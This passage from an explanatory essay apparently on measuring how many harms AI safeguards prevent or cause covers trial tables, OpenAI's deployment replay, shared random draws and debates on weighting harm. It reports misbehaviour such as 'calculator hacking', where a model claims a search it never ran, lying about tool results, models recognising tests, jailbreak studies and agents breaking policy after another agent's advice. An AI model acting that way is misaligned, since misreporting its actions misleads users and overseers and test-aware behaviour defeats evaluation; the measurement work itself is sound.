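|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Pass | 1 | 1 | Harmful under both conditions |
| Harmful | Block | 1 | 0 | Prevented harm |
| Harmless | Pass | 0 | 0 | Harmful under neither |
| Harmless | Block | 0 | 0 | Harmful under neither |

No row is an induced harm, so monotonicity holds by construction. If the filter would have blocked 80 of the 120 harmful drafts, the one-way population is the right one and the outcome correlation is 0.58. The developer can fill in the same table for the safeguarded arm by keeping the drafts the filter blocked.

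A filter that asks the model to try again, instead of refusing, can cause a harmful output if it blocks a harmless draft and the second attempt is harmful. The silent log would therefore have to include the second attempt too.

The log also can't show what users would have done after a refusal, because users in the unfiltered arm never see one. In the earlier example with retries, a silent log would show 80 prevented harms per 100,000 first attempts but miss the 13 successful retries that reduce the net benefit to 67. A refusal could even induce harm in the conversation as a whole, if a false alarm on a harmless draft led the user to rephrase the request in a way that drew a harmful answer. Only the arm with the live filter can capture how users respond to refusals.

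### Deployment Simulation

A system prompt, extra safety training or a new model version changes the response itself, so the developer has to generate a second one. OpenAI does this in Deployment Simulation, a forecasting method similar to the one behind its GPT-5.5 estimates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and have the new model write the next response to each. Their forecast is the share of these responses that a grader labels as violating. After the release, they check the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

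OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The tests tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about tool results. The real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 for a test on deliberately difficult prompts. Across all categories, including deceptive behaviour, replay got 84% of the large changes right. The median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5.

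A model is also unlikely to behave unusually well because it has recognised a replay. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it classified nearly all standard test prompts as tests.

The 92% makes the method look better than it is. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did better mainly in the categories where the rate changed a lot. The team also revised its method and finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

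Replay's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the replay environment, such as differences in the software or in how tools responded. This gap explained most of the largest errors, and using prompts written for the previous model contributed less. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

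Rates also drift while a single model is deployed. In the typical category, they varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation between weeks. Having both systems answer the same prompts keeps this drift out of the comparison.

### What pairing the answers would add

Williams and colleagues report how often each model misbehaves, but not how many prompts change from one label to the other. For harassment, the replayed rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Like the two harm rates from a live trial, these rates are consistent with anywhere from zero to 36.5 induced harms per 100,000. The developer can fill in the whole table by grading both models' answers to each prompt and counting the four combinations.

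Both answers should come from the same replay environment. In production, the harassment rates were 56.0 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4, much higher than in replay. If a developer paired GPT-5.2's logged answers with GPT-5.4's replayed ones, the harassment rate would seem to fall from 56.0 to 36.5, and many of the apparently prevented harms would come from the change of environment.

### Chance within a prompt

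Language models generate text partly at random, so even in a perfect environment, a pair of answers is only one random draw from each system.

Let p0(x) and p1(x) now stand for the chances that a single prompt x gets a harmful answer without and with the safeguard. The covariance of the two outcomes, which determines their correlation once we know the harm rates, has two parts:

Cov(Y(0), Y(1)) = Cov(p0(x), p1(x)) + average of Cov(Y(0), Y(1) given x)

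The first term is the covariance between prompts. It is large when the prompts that are risky for one system are also risky for the other. The second is the covariance within prompts, which is positive if, on a given prompt, one system is more likely to produce a harmful output when the other does.

Replaying the prompts with fresh random draws for each system estimates the first term and makes the second zero, because independent draws have no covariance. A prompt x then counts as an induced harm with probability p1(x) × (1 − p0(x)).

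Cases A and B from the previous section show how much the second term can matter. The safeguard cuts the harm rate among risky prompts from 60% to 20% in case A and from 90% to 30% in case B. Suppose all risky prompts within each case have the same chance of harm.

| Per 100,000 prompts | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome correlation with independent draws | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Induced harms with independent draws | 16 | 4 |
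| Fewest induced harms under any pairing of draws | 0 | 0 |
| Most induced harms under any pairing of draws | 40 | 13 |
| Harmless-to-harmful changes when the system without the safeguard answers twice | 48 | 12 |

In both cases, rerunning the unchanged system produces three times as many harmless-to-harmful changes as adding the safeguard does. In case A, the safeguard makes no prompt riskier. The 16 induced harms come from prompts that happened to get a harmless answer without the safeguard and a harmful one with it. It is debatable whether these should count as harms the safeguard caused.

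Replay can still distinguish populations that look the same in a trial. In the previous section's version of case A, the safeguard makes the answers to 40 indirect requests harmful, so replay would show 40 induced harms instead of 16. Each repeat would identify the same 40 prompts.

A developer can generate many answers to each prompt to estimate p0(x) and p1(x), then add up the increases in risk, max(0, p1(x) − p0(x)). The sum is Kallus's lower bound with every prompt as its own group. It is 0 in the original case A and 40 in the version with indirect requests. The sum counts only risk that the safeguard added, so it does not depend on how the analyst pairs the random draws.

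### Giving both systems the same random numbers

The covariance within prompts is no longer zero if the two systems share their random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To choose one, their software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Coupled generation uses the same random numbers for both models at each step, so they pick the same token if they assign the same probabilities.

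This way of choosing tokens has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose one model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the random numbers select A. If the other model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, the same random numbers must select A again, because A is more likely relative to B than it was under the first model.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues work out what this means for a prompt with two possible answers, each one token long. The next table applies their result to a risky prompt from case A that has one harmful and one harmless answer.

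| Random draws | Chance of a prevented harm | Chance of an induced harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 8% | 40% |
| Shared | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Case A has 200 risky prompts per 100,000. On these, independent draws give 96 prevented harms and 16 induced harms, while shared draws give 80 prevented and none induced. Each system's harm rate is the same either way, because sharing random numbers only changes how the two systems' answers are paired.

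Sharing also makes the estimated difference between the systems more precise when their outcomes are positively correlated. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two coupled scores. In an experiment with two small Llama models on questions about computer science, coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models but was almost zero for very different ones.

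*SafeStart* contains a similar result. It compares the language model Qwen1.5-MoE with a lower-compute setting of the same model, using a jailbreak that forbids refusals. In each of three runs with random sampling, both versions used the same seed, the number that determines the random draws. The original model's rate of harmful answers varied from 39% to 54% between runs, but the increase caused by the lower-compute setting stayed between 16.5 and 17.6 percentage points.

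Shared draws are less helpful for counting induced harms, because the result for a single token may not hold for a long response. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and reused the same random numbers. The new story began the same way but ended with lovers reuniting, whereas in the original Lyra lost everyone she loved. Across 4,000 altered responses, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did, but the text still changed. A safeguard that lowers the risk of every prompt can therefore still induce some harms under shared draws.

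Replays can also share random numbers in more than one way. Suppose a single number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides the answer to a risky prompt in case A. Without the safeguard, the answer is harmful if u is below 0.6. With it, one rule makes the answer harmful if u is below 0.2, and another makes it harmful if u is above 0.8. Both rules give a harm rate of 20%. The first induces no harms, but the second induces 40 per 100,000.

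Chatzi and colleagues point out that different random mechanisms can produce the same token probabilities but imply different counterfactual outcomes. They favour counterfactual stability but cite critics who argue that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. A live service does not normally set aside its random numbers for reuse, so there is usually no fact about which numbers the other system would have drawn.

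Whether models are compared using independent or shared random draws can change the conclusions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a judge model compare answers from six models. A Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were independent, but came first alone when they were shared. Wins and losses in these comparisons depend on how the draws are paired, just as prevented and induced harms do.

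A developer should therefore use shared draws to measure the net effect more precisely, not to show that a safeguard induces no harm. For induced harms, independent draws are a clearer convention, and the total increase in risk can be measured without choosing a convention. Shared draws also require that the two systems have the same token vocabulary and that the developer can access the token probabilities. Both requirements are easy to meet when comparing one model with and without a system prompt, but outside researchers testing a commercial model usually can't access the probabilities.

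### How often labels flip

Published replays show that individual outcomes can change a lot even when totals do not. In *SafeStart*, each version of a model answered the same 472 harmful requests. The models always chose the most probable token in the main tests, but reruns gave different answers because graphics processors do not reproduce their calculations exactly when requests arrive in a different order.

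*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) replayed decisions made by teams of AI agents. In each team, one agent recommended an action to another, which then acted. Zhu kept everything before that message fixed and ran the second agent with and without the message. Here, withholding the message stands in for the safeguard, and an action that breaks the policy counts as harmful.

| What changed | Harmful before | Harmful after | Harmful to harmless | Harmless to harmful | Correlation |
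|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, plain requests, cheaper setting | 36 | 36 | 14 | 14 | 0.58 |
| The same requests, rerun only | 36 | 35 | 5 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, jailbreak, cheaper setting | 220 | 307 | 14 | 101 | 0.56 |
| The same requests, rerun only | 220 | 218 | 11 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Moonlight-16B, plain requests, cheaper setting | 176 | 153 | 38 | 15 | 0.76 |
| The same requests, rerun only | 176 | 170 | 12 | 6 | 0.92 |
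| Agent teams, message withheld (959 cases) | 218 | 40 | 209 | 31 | about 0 |

The formula in the first section gives the correlations from the counts. They apply to these test prompts, and the correlation over ordinary traffic could be quite different.

*SafeStart* applies McNemar's test, which compares the number of label changes in each direction. Under the jailbreak, the cheaper setting changed 101 labels one way and 14 the other, an effect the test easily detects. On plain requests, it changed 14 labels each way, so the net change is zero and the test detects no effect. But the rerun changed only 9 labels, and those 28 changes are too many more to be chance.

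Rerun noise varied widely between models and prompts. Across 84 comparisons between runs of unchanged models, up to 12.5% of labels changed, but the net change never exceeded 2.75 percentage points. The noise was greater with a jailbreak that hides the harmful request among unrelated tasks. Rerunning Qwen1.5-MoE on those prompts changed 103 of the 472 labels, 53 in one direction and 50 in the other.

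Subtracting the rerun's harmless-to-harmful changes from the safeguard's does not measure induced harms. In case A, it would give 16 − 48, which is negative. The chance of such a change is p1(x) × (1 − p0(x)) between systems and p0(x) × (1 − p0(x)) on a rerun, so a safeguard that lowers risk produces fewer of these changes than a rerun does.

The subtraction is still useful when the result is positive. If no prompt became riskier, the safeguard should not produce more harmless-to-harmful changes than a rerun, apart from sampling error. Any excess is a lower bound on the total increase in risk. Moonlight-16B had 15 such changes under the cheaper setting and 6 on the rerun. This suggests that some prompts became riskier even though harmful answers fell by 23, but the counts are small, so chance could explain part of the gap.

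The agent experiment looks more like the two-way population. Withholding the message cut violations from 218 to 40, but 31 of those 40 were new. The correlation is almost exactly zero, so whether a case broke the policy with the message barely predicts whether it did so without it. Zhu warns that looking only at the 218 original violations, 96% of which disappeared, would overstate the benefit.

Chance probably explains some of the 31. Zhu resent identical prompts in 192 cases, and the agent's action changed in 14 of them (7.3%) across an earlier run and two repeats. But replacing the messages may also have caused some violations, because many of them advised the second agent to check the requirements before acting. None of the 713 cases with that advice led to a violation, but 39 did when neutral text replaced the message. The tasks were artificial and involved a single action each, so the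 experiment shows that a protective measure can induce harm, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Conversations, tools and rare harms

Deployment Simulation regenerates one response and does not continue the conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of harm rates. This finding is less reassuring for a paired comparison, because a user's reaction to a single changed response can lead to a very different conversation. A longer replay needs another model to play the user, and the result depends on how realistically that model reacts to a refusal.

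A related problem is that the safeguard may already have influenced the conversation before the replayed message. If a harmful response appears in the fifth turn of a safeguarded conversation, replaying that turn without the safeguard shows what the other system would have done from that point on, but not whether the conversation would have reached that point. Only the first message avoids this problem, and only if the user has not learned from earlier conversations how the system behaves.

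Tools are harder to replay than text. A coding agent may edit files or call services whose state has since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to measure. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools in a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

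Using the original session can also affect the pairing, because the simulator can return the same result to both systems when they make the same call. The systems then share the chance variation in that result as well. This works less well once the new system starts making different calls.

Outside researchers can replay public conversations, but with larger errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by at most a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents than in the others, probably because WildChat contains few such conversations.

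Some harms are too rare for replay to measure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The rate of induced harms can fall below this limit even when the overall harm rate is above it. If the safeguard induced 0.2 harms per 100,000 prompts, a replay of a million prompts would find two on average.

Users also adapt to the system they are using, and the old prompts were written for the old system. If a new safeguard refuses more often, people may reword their requests or stop asking, and a more capable model may attract new kinds of request. Replaying the same logs more times cannot reveal these changes.

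### Combining replay with a live trial

A live trial shows how users react, and replay provides the comparison for individual prompts that the trial lacks. The most efficient way to combine them is to start by replaying the prompts that led to harmful responses in the trial, after people have checked the grader's labels.

Suppose for simplicity that every harmful response in the running example answers a first message. The developer takes the 40 prompts that got a harmful response in the safeguarded arm and runs each one 25 times through the system without the safeguard. That takes 1,000 new responses instead of at least 100,000. The share of harmless answers, multiplied by 40, estimates the number of induced harms under independent draws.

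| Population | Harmful answers when the other system replays the 40 prompts | Estimated induced harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60% | 16 |
| Case B | 90% | 4 |
| Case A with 40 indirect requests | 0% | 40 |

This works because a prompt x produces a harmful response in the safeguarded arm with probability p1(x), and replaying it without the safeguard estimates 1 − p0(x), the probability of a harmless response. Multiplying the two gives the probability of an induced harm, which is a harmful response that would not have occurred without the safeguard. In case A, the 95% interval would be about 11 to 21 per 100,000, compared with 0 to about 50 from the trial alone.

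The developer can also replay the 120 harmful prompts from the unprotected arm through the safeguarded system. In case A, 80% of the answers would be harmless, which gives 96 prevented harms. Subtracting the 16 induced harms gives 80, the same as the difference in the trial. If the replay result and the trial difference disagree by more than sampling error, something is wrong with the replay.

This check misses errors that make both systems look safer by the same proportion. In case A, if the replay environment made both look a third safer, the difference would still be 80, but the estimates of prevented and induced harms would be too high, at 104 and 24 instead of 96 and 16. The developer should therefore also replay a large random sample of prompts from the unprotected arm through the unprotected system, which should give about 120 harmful responses per 100,000. OpenAI's harassment figures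 would have failed this test, since the replayed rate for GPT-5.2 was a third below the real one.

When a harmful response comes later in a conversation, the developer can replay from that point. The developer should report these cases separately, because the two systems might have led the user to different points. The trial's totals still include everything that happened in those conversations, such as retries after a refusal. If most of the harm occurs in later turns, replay will account for only a small part of the trial's result.

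Replay can also provide evidence about individual responses. If the unprotected system gives no harmful answer in 25 attempts at one of the 40 prompts, its risk on that prompt is probably below about 11%, so the safeguarded system's harmful response would have been unlikely without the safeguard. To find out whether the safeguard raised the risk or the user was unlucky, the developer also has to run the safeguarded system on that prompt again. The original response should not count towards this estimate, because the developer chose the prompt on the basis of that response.

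## Should a decision depend on harms caused as well as on the net number averted?

Replay can estimate how many harms a safeguard induces, but a developer may doubt that the number matters. At the harm rates in the running example, the next million conversations will include about 1,200 harmful ones without the safeguard and 400 with it, however many of the 400 the safeguard induces. Statisticians disagree about whether the decision to deploy should depend on the number of induced harms. In this example, that number can change the decision only for a developer who thinks causing one harm is at least two or three times as bad as failing to prevent one.

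### The case for using only the harm rates

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that a doctor should compare the expected outcomes under each treatment, which requires only the two rates. They were responding to Judea Pearl and others, who want treatment decisions to depend on how each individual would fare with and without the treatment, an approach Dawid and Senn call "dangerously misguided".

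*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes an imaginary drug that raises men's recovery rate from 21% to 49%. The drug saves 49% of men and kills the 21% who would have recovered without it. If a death the drug causes counts three times as much as a life it saves, the score is 49 − 3 × 21 = −14, and men should not get the drug, which leaves their recovery rate at 21%.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) conclude in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that more people will usually die when policy-makers weight outcomes this way. With a safeguard, the result is more harmful outputs. A developer who rejected the safeguard in the running example because it might induce 40 harms per 100,000 conversations would be accepting 80 more harmful conversations overall.

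Nobody could check such a decision after launch, either. The developer can count harmful outputs and see whether the rate is 40 per 100,000, but cannot tell from any count how many of the 40 the safeguard caused.

Dawid goes further and questions whether the four types of unit exist at all. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, quote a 2012 paper by Dawid and Vanessa Didelez that compares the types to an imaginary can-opener. If no "real-world pre-treatment variable" corresponds to a patient's type, nobody can find out which type a patient is, and an analysis by type may have no bearing on the real world.

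This objection partly applies to language models, because a conversation has no fixed type before the model generates its response. But each prompt still has a definite risk under each system, and replay can measure it. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a similar compromise. It accepts Dawid's point that we should not assume every outcome is determined in advance, and generalises Pearl's theory to allow for chance.

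### The case for counting induced harms separately

Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% without it. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, everyone should want it in the first case, but Mueller and Pearl expect people who do not urgently need the pain relief to refuse it in the second.

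For a patient choosing for themselves, the pain relief seems enough to decide the matter, because a patient who cannot tell which group they are in has a 10% chance of dying in every case. Mueller and Pearl point out that patients may have their own beliefs about their risk, for example because a relative took the drug and recovered. But if that is good evidence about the patient's risk, a doctor who uses only rates can take it into account too.

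The case for considering only the net number is weaker when one party chooses for many others. In the two-way population, the safeguard the developer added causes 40 people per 100,000 to get a harmful response and spares 120 others. Many of us think that injuring someone is worse than failing to protect someone, and that sparing one person does not fully make up for injuring another, and a developer can agree while accepting the totals.

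*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) puts this view into mathematical form. The harm an action does is the amount by which the outcome would have been better under a default action, and its benefit is the amount by which the outcome would have been worse. The net effect is the benefit minus the harm, and a decision-maker can weight the two differently.

Another approach is to limit the share of people harmed. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning Under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compare a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. The first has the larger net benefit, 20% against 15%, but they prefer the second. Anyone who weights harm at least 1.17 times as heavily as benefit would agree.

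Their method chooses the best policy whose upper bound on induced harm stays below a limit. This works badly for rare harmful outputs, because the upper bound is then the harm rate with the safeguard. If a safeguard cuts harmful conversations from 120 to 40 per 100,000, the upper bound is 40, so a limit of 20 would rule it out. The same limit would allow the unprotected system, with its rate of 120, because doing nothing induces no harm by definition. A developer should therefore not set such a limit until replay or other evidence has narrowed the range of possible induced harms.

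Medicine's "first, do no harm" gives less support than it seems to for putting extra weight on harms caused. *The Application Matters* (2026) argues that the principle concerns the relationship between one physician and one patient, which a formula for weighting outcomes cannot capture. Sarvet and Stensrud add that under modern medical ethics, physicians are expected to meet a standard of due care. A physician can meet it by choosing either of two treatments with equal death rates, even if each kills some patients whom the other would have saved.

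The law does not clearly require such a count either. On one interpretation of US malpractice law that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, a provider is liable only if it was possible to determine at the time that the bad outcome would not happen "but for" the treatment. They argue that this amounts to requiring a bad outcome rate of 100% with the treatment and 0% without it, which are both ordinary rates. In the version of case A with 40 indirect requests, replay would show this pattern, because those prompts always get a harmful answer with the safeguard and never without it.

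### Provable harm shows up in the rates

In Mueller and Pearl's drug example, the trial gives the same result for men and women. They discover that the drug kills some men but no women only when they add a survey of what patients chose for themselves. It seems a comparison of rates would miss this danger.

In the survey, 70% of men take the drug, and 70% survive in both groups, those who take it and those who don't. Men who take it and survive are therefore 49% of all men. In the trial, 49% of men given the drug survive. The men who choose the drug already account for all of that 49%, so the men who avoid it would all have died on it. Since 70% of the men who avoid it survive, 21% of all men survive without the drug but would be killed by it.

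Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the same data give separate survival rates for the men who would choose the drug and those who would avoid it. The drug raises survival from 0% to 70% among the choosers and lowers it from 70% to 0% among the avoiders. A doctor who knew only these rates would treat the choosers and not the avoiders, and 70% of all men would survive. They prove that whenever properly combined data from a trial and from people's own choices show that a treatment harms someone, the data also identify a group that it harms on average.

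The medication example from the section on prompts and users has the same structure. The safeguard raised harmful conversations about medication from 5 to 15, so switching it off for that topic would cut the total from 40 to 30, and both sides of the dispute would recommend doing so. They disagree only when the developer cannot treat the groups differently, or when the data don't show whether the safeguard causes harm.

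### Bad luck and added risk

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test the weighting idea on a choice between two guns, one that kills the player with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. Anyone would switch to the second. But if the outcomes are independent, switching "saves" 6 players in 42 and "kills" 5. If the deaths caused by switching count double, the score is 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, so a player following the rule would keep the more dangerous gun.

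They then use the same numbers in a story about a snakebite. The current antidote fails in the one sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one seventh who have a different condition. Switching would sacrifice particular people whom the old antidote would have saved, so reluctance to switch is no longer absurd. To handle both stories, they apply the extra weight to changes in each person's probability of survival. In the roulette game everyone's chance improves by 1/42, so there is no loss to weight.

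Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the roulette result looks silly only because of the setting. Suppose 1/7 of people are rearrested if a judge imposes cash bail and 1/6 if the judge releases them without it. If each person's outcomes under bail and release are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of people and causes it for about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harms caused by state coercion could reasonably prefer release. Koch et al. also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's method is ambiguous, since two formulas that agree whenever outcomes are certain can recommend different guns.

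Both situations can arise with safeguards. In the original case A, the safeguard makes no prompt riskier, so the 16 induced harms are bad luck, like a death from the safer gun. In the version with 40 indirect requests, the safeguard makes those requests dangerous, which is closer to the snakebite. A developer who wants to give induced harms extra weight should probably apply it to increases in a prompt's risk. The safeguard in the original case A would then receive no extra penalty.

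### Circular rankings and defaults

Weighting harm can also produce circular rankings. In a hypothetical example in *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), at least half of tuberculosis patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the change helped at least as many patients as it harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment.

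Comparing safeguards in pairs cannot give an inconsistent ranking if harms caused and averted have equal weight and every outcome is either harmful or harmless. In that case, the share helped minus the share harmed equals the difference between the two rates of harm. The ranking could be inconsistent if a developer grades harm on several levels and compares three safeguards in pairs. Koch and colleagues show that the preferences behind such rankings satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the axioms are applied to all the potential outcomes together, not just the outcome that occurs. Evaluating all the safeguards at once, with a single set of weights, always gives a consistent ranking.

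A consistent rule still needs a default option, and the choice of default can change the decision. Suppose the two-way population is the true one and an induced harm counts four times as much as a prevented one. Adding the safeguard scores 120 − 4 × 40 = −40, so a developer without it should not add it. Removing it would prevent 40 harms and cause 120, which scores 40 − 4 × 120 = −440, so a developer who already has it should keep it. Both developers keep their current system, although one system produces three times as much harm as the other. This is a serious weakness of large weights, especially for a new product with no obvious default.

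### How heavy must the weight be?

Let an induced harm count w times as much as a prevented one. The safeguard prevents 80 + I harms per 100,000 conversations and induces I, so its value, measured in prevented harms, is

(80 + I) − w × I = 80 − (w − 1) × I

If w = 1, I drops out. For any other w, the trial alone cannot determine the value. Koch and colleagues explain that, with two options, if a trial can determine the average of a weighting, that weighting leads to the same choice as some weighting that depends only on the observed outcomes.

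| Weight w | Value if I = 0 | Value if I = 10 | Value if I = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | −80 |
| 10 | 80 | −10 | −280 |

In the worst case, the safeguard induces all 40 remaining harms and prevents all 120 original harms. It is still worthwhile if 120 is more than 40w, or w is below 3. For any safeguard against rare harms, this threshold is p0/p1, the relative risk that also set the lower bound on the probability of causation. The 95% interval for the relative risk starts at about 2.1, so a cautious developer should use 2.1 instead of 3. Uncorrected false alarms from the grader would lower the threshold further.

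Instead of planning for the worst case when I is unknown, a developer could minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the value lost by making the wrong choice. At w = 5, launching and rejecting the safeguard could each lose 80, so a developer following this rule would launch for any weight below 5. Sarvet and Stensrud count this freedom to choose a rule as a further drawback of weighting. Evidence about I reduces the problem. If replay showed that the safeguard induced at most 20 harms, launching would be right for any weight below 5 even in the worst case.

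A moderate weight on induced harms can easily change the decision when the net effect is small. If the safeguard cut harmful conversations only from 120 to 110, the threshold would be about 1.09. With a weight of 1.5, the safeguard would do more harm than good if it induced more than 20 harms, and the rates are consistent with up to 110.

The threshold is also lower when the alternative is another safeguard. Suppose a filter that can only block responses cuts harmful conversations from 120 to 60. The safeguard that cuts them to 40 has the lower rate, but the filter is worth 60 whatever the weight w, because it causes no harmful conversations. In the worst case, the safeguard is worth more than the filter only if w is below 1.5.

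The dispute can also matter when the induced harms fall mainly on one group. In the medication example, suppose the developer must use one system prompt for every topic. The safeguard induces at least 10 harms, so with a weight above 9 the developer should reject it even in the best case. But a developer who is worried about this group can see that its harm rate triples without choosing a weight or knowing a correlation, and can decide whether that is acceptable given the 90 fewer harmful conversations elsewhere.

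### Refusals are a separate cost

A safeguard may also refuse legitimate requests, as the filter tested by Cognetti and Krishnamachari did. These refusals are a real drawback, but they should count towards I only if the grading policy classes them as harmful outputs in advance, as it might for a curt refusal to someone in crisis.

Suppose the safeguard in the running example also raises refusals of legitimate requests from 200 to 500 per 100,000 conversations. Adding the 300 extra refusals to the 40 harmful conversations that occur with the safeguard would give 340 "harms", compared with 120 without it, and make an effective safeguard look dangerous. The developer should grade refusals as a second outcome. The increase of 300 is the difference between the refusal rates in the two arms, so calculating it doesn't require a correlation.

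The developer then has to decide how bad a refusal is compared with a harmful output. If a refusal is c times as bad, the safeguard's value with w = 1 is 80 − 300c, which is positive if c is below about 0.27. With w = 2 and the largest possible number of induced harms, c must be below about 0.13. For many safeguards, the choice of c will probably affect the decision more than the weight on induced harms does.

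If a refusal leads to a reworded request and an induced harm, the harmful answer counts towards I, but the refusal does not. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through an intermediate step, such as a drug's side effects. Even a randomised trial can give only bounds on each part. The distinction is still useful, because a developer might fix harm that follows refusals by rewriting the refusal message while keeping the safeguard.
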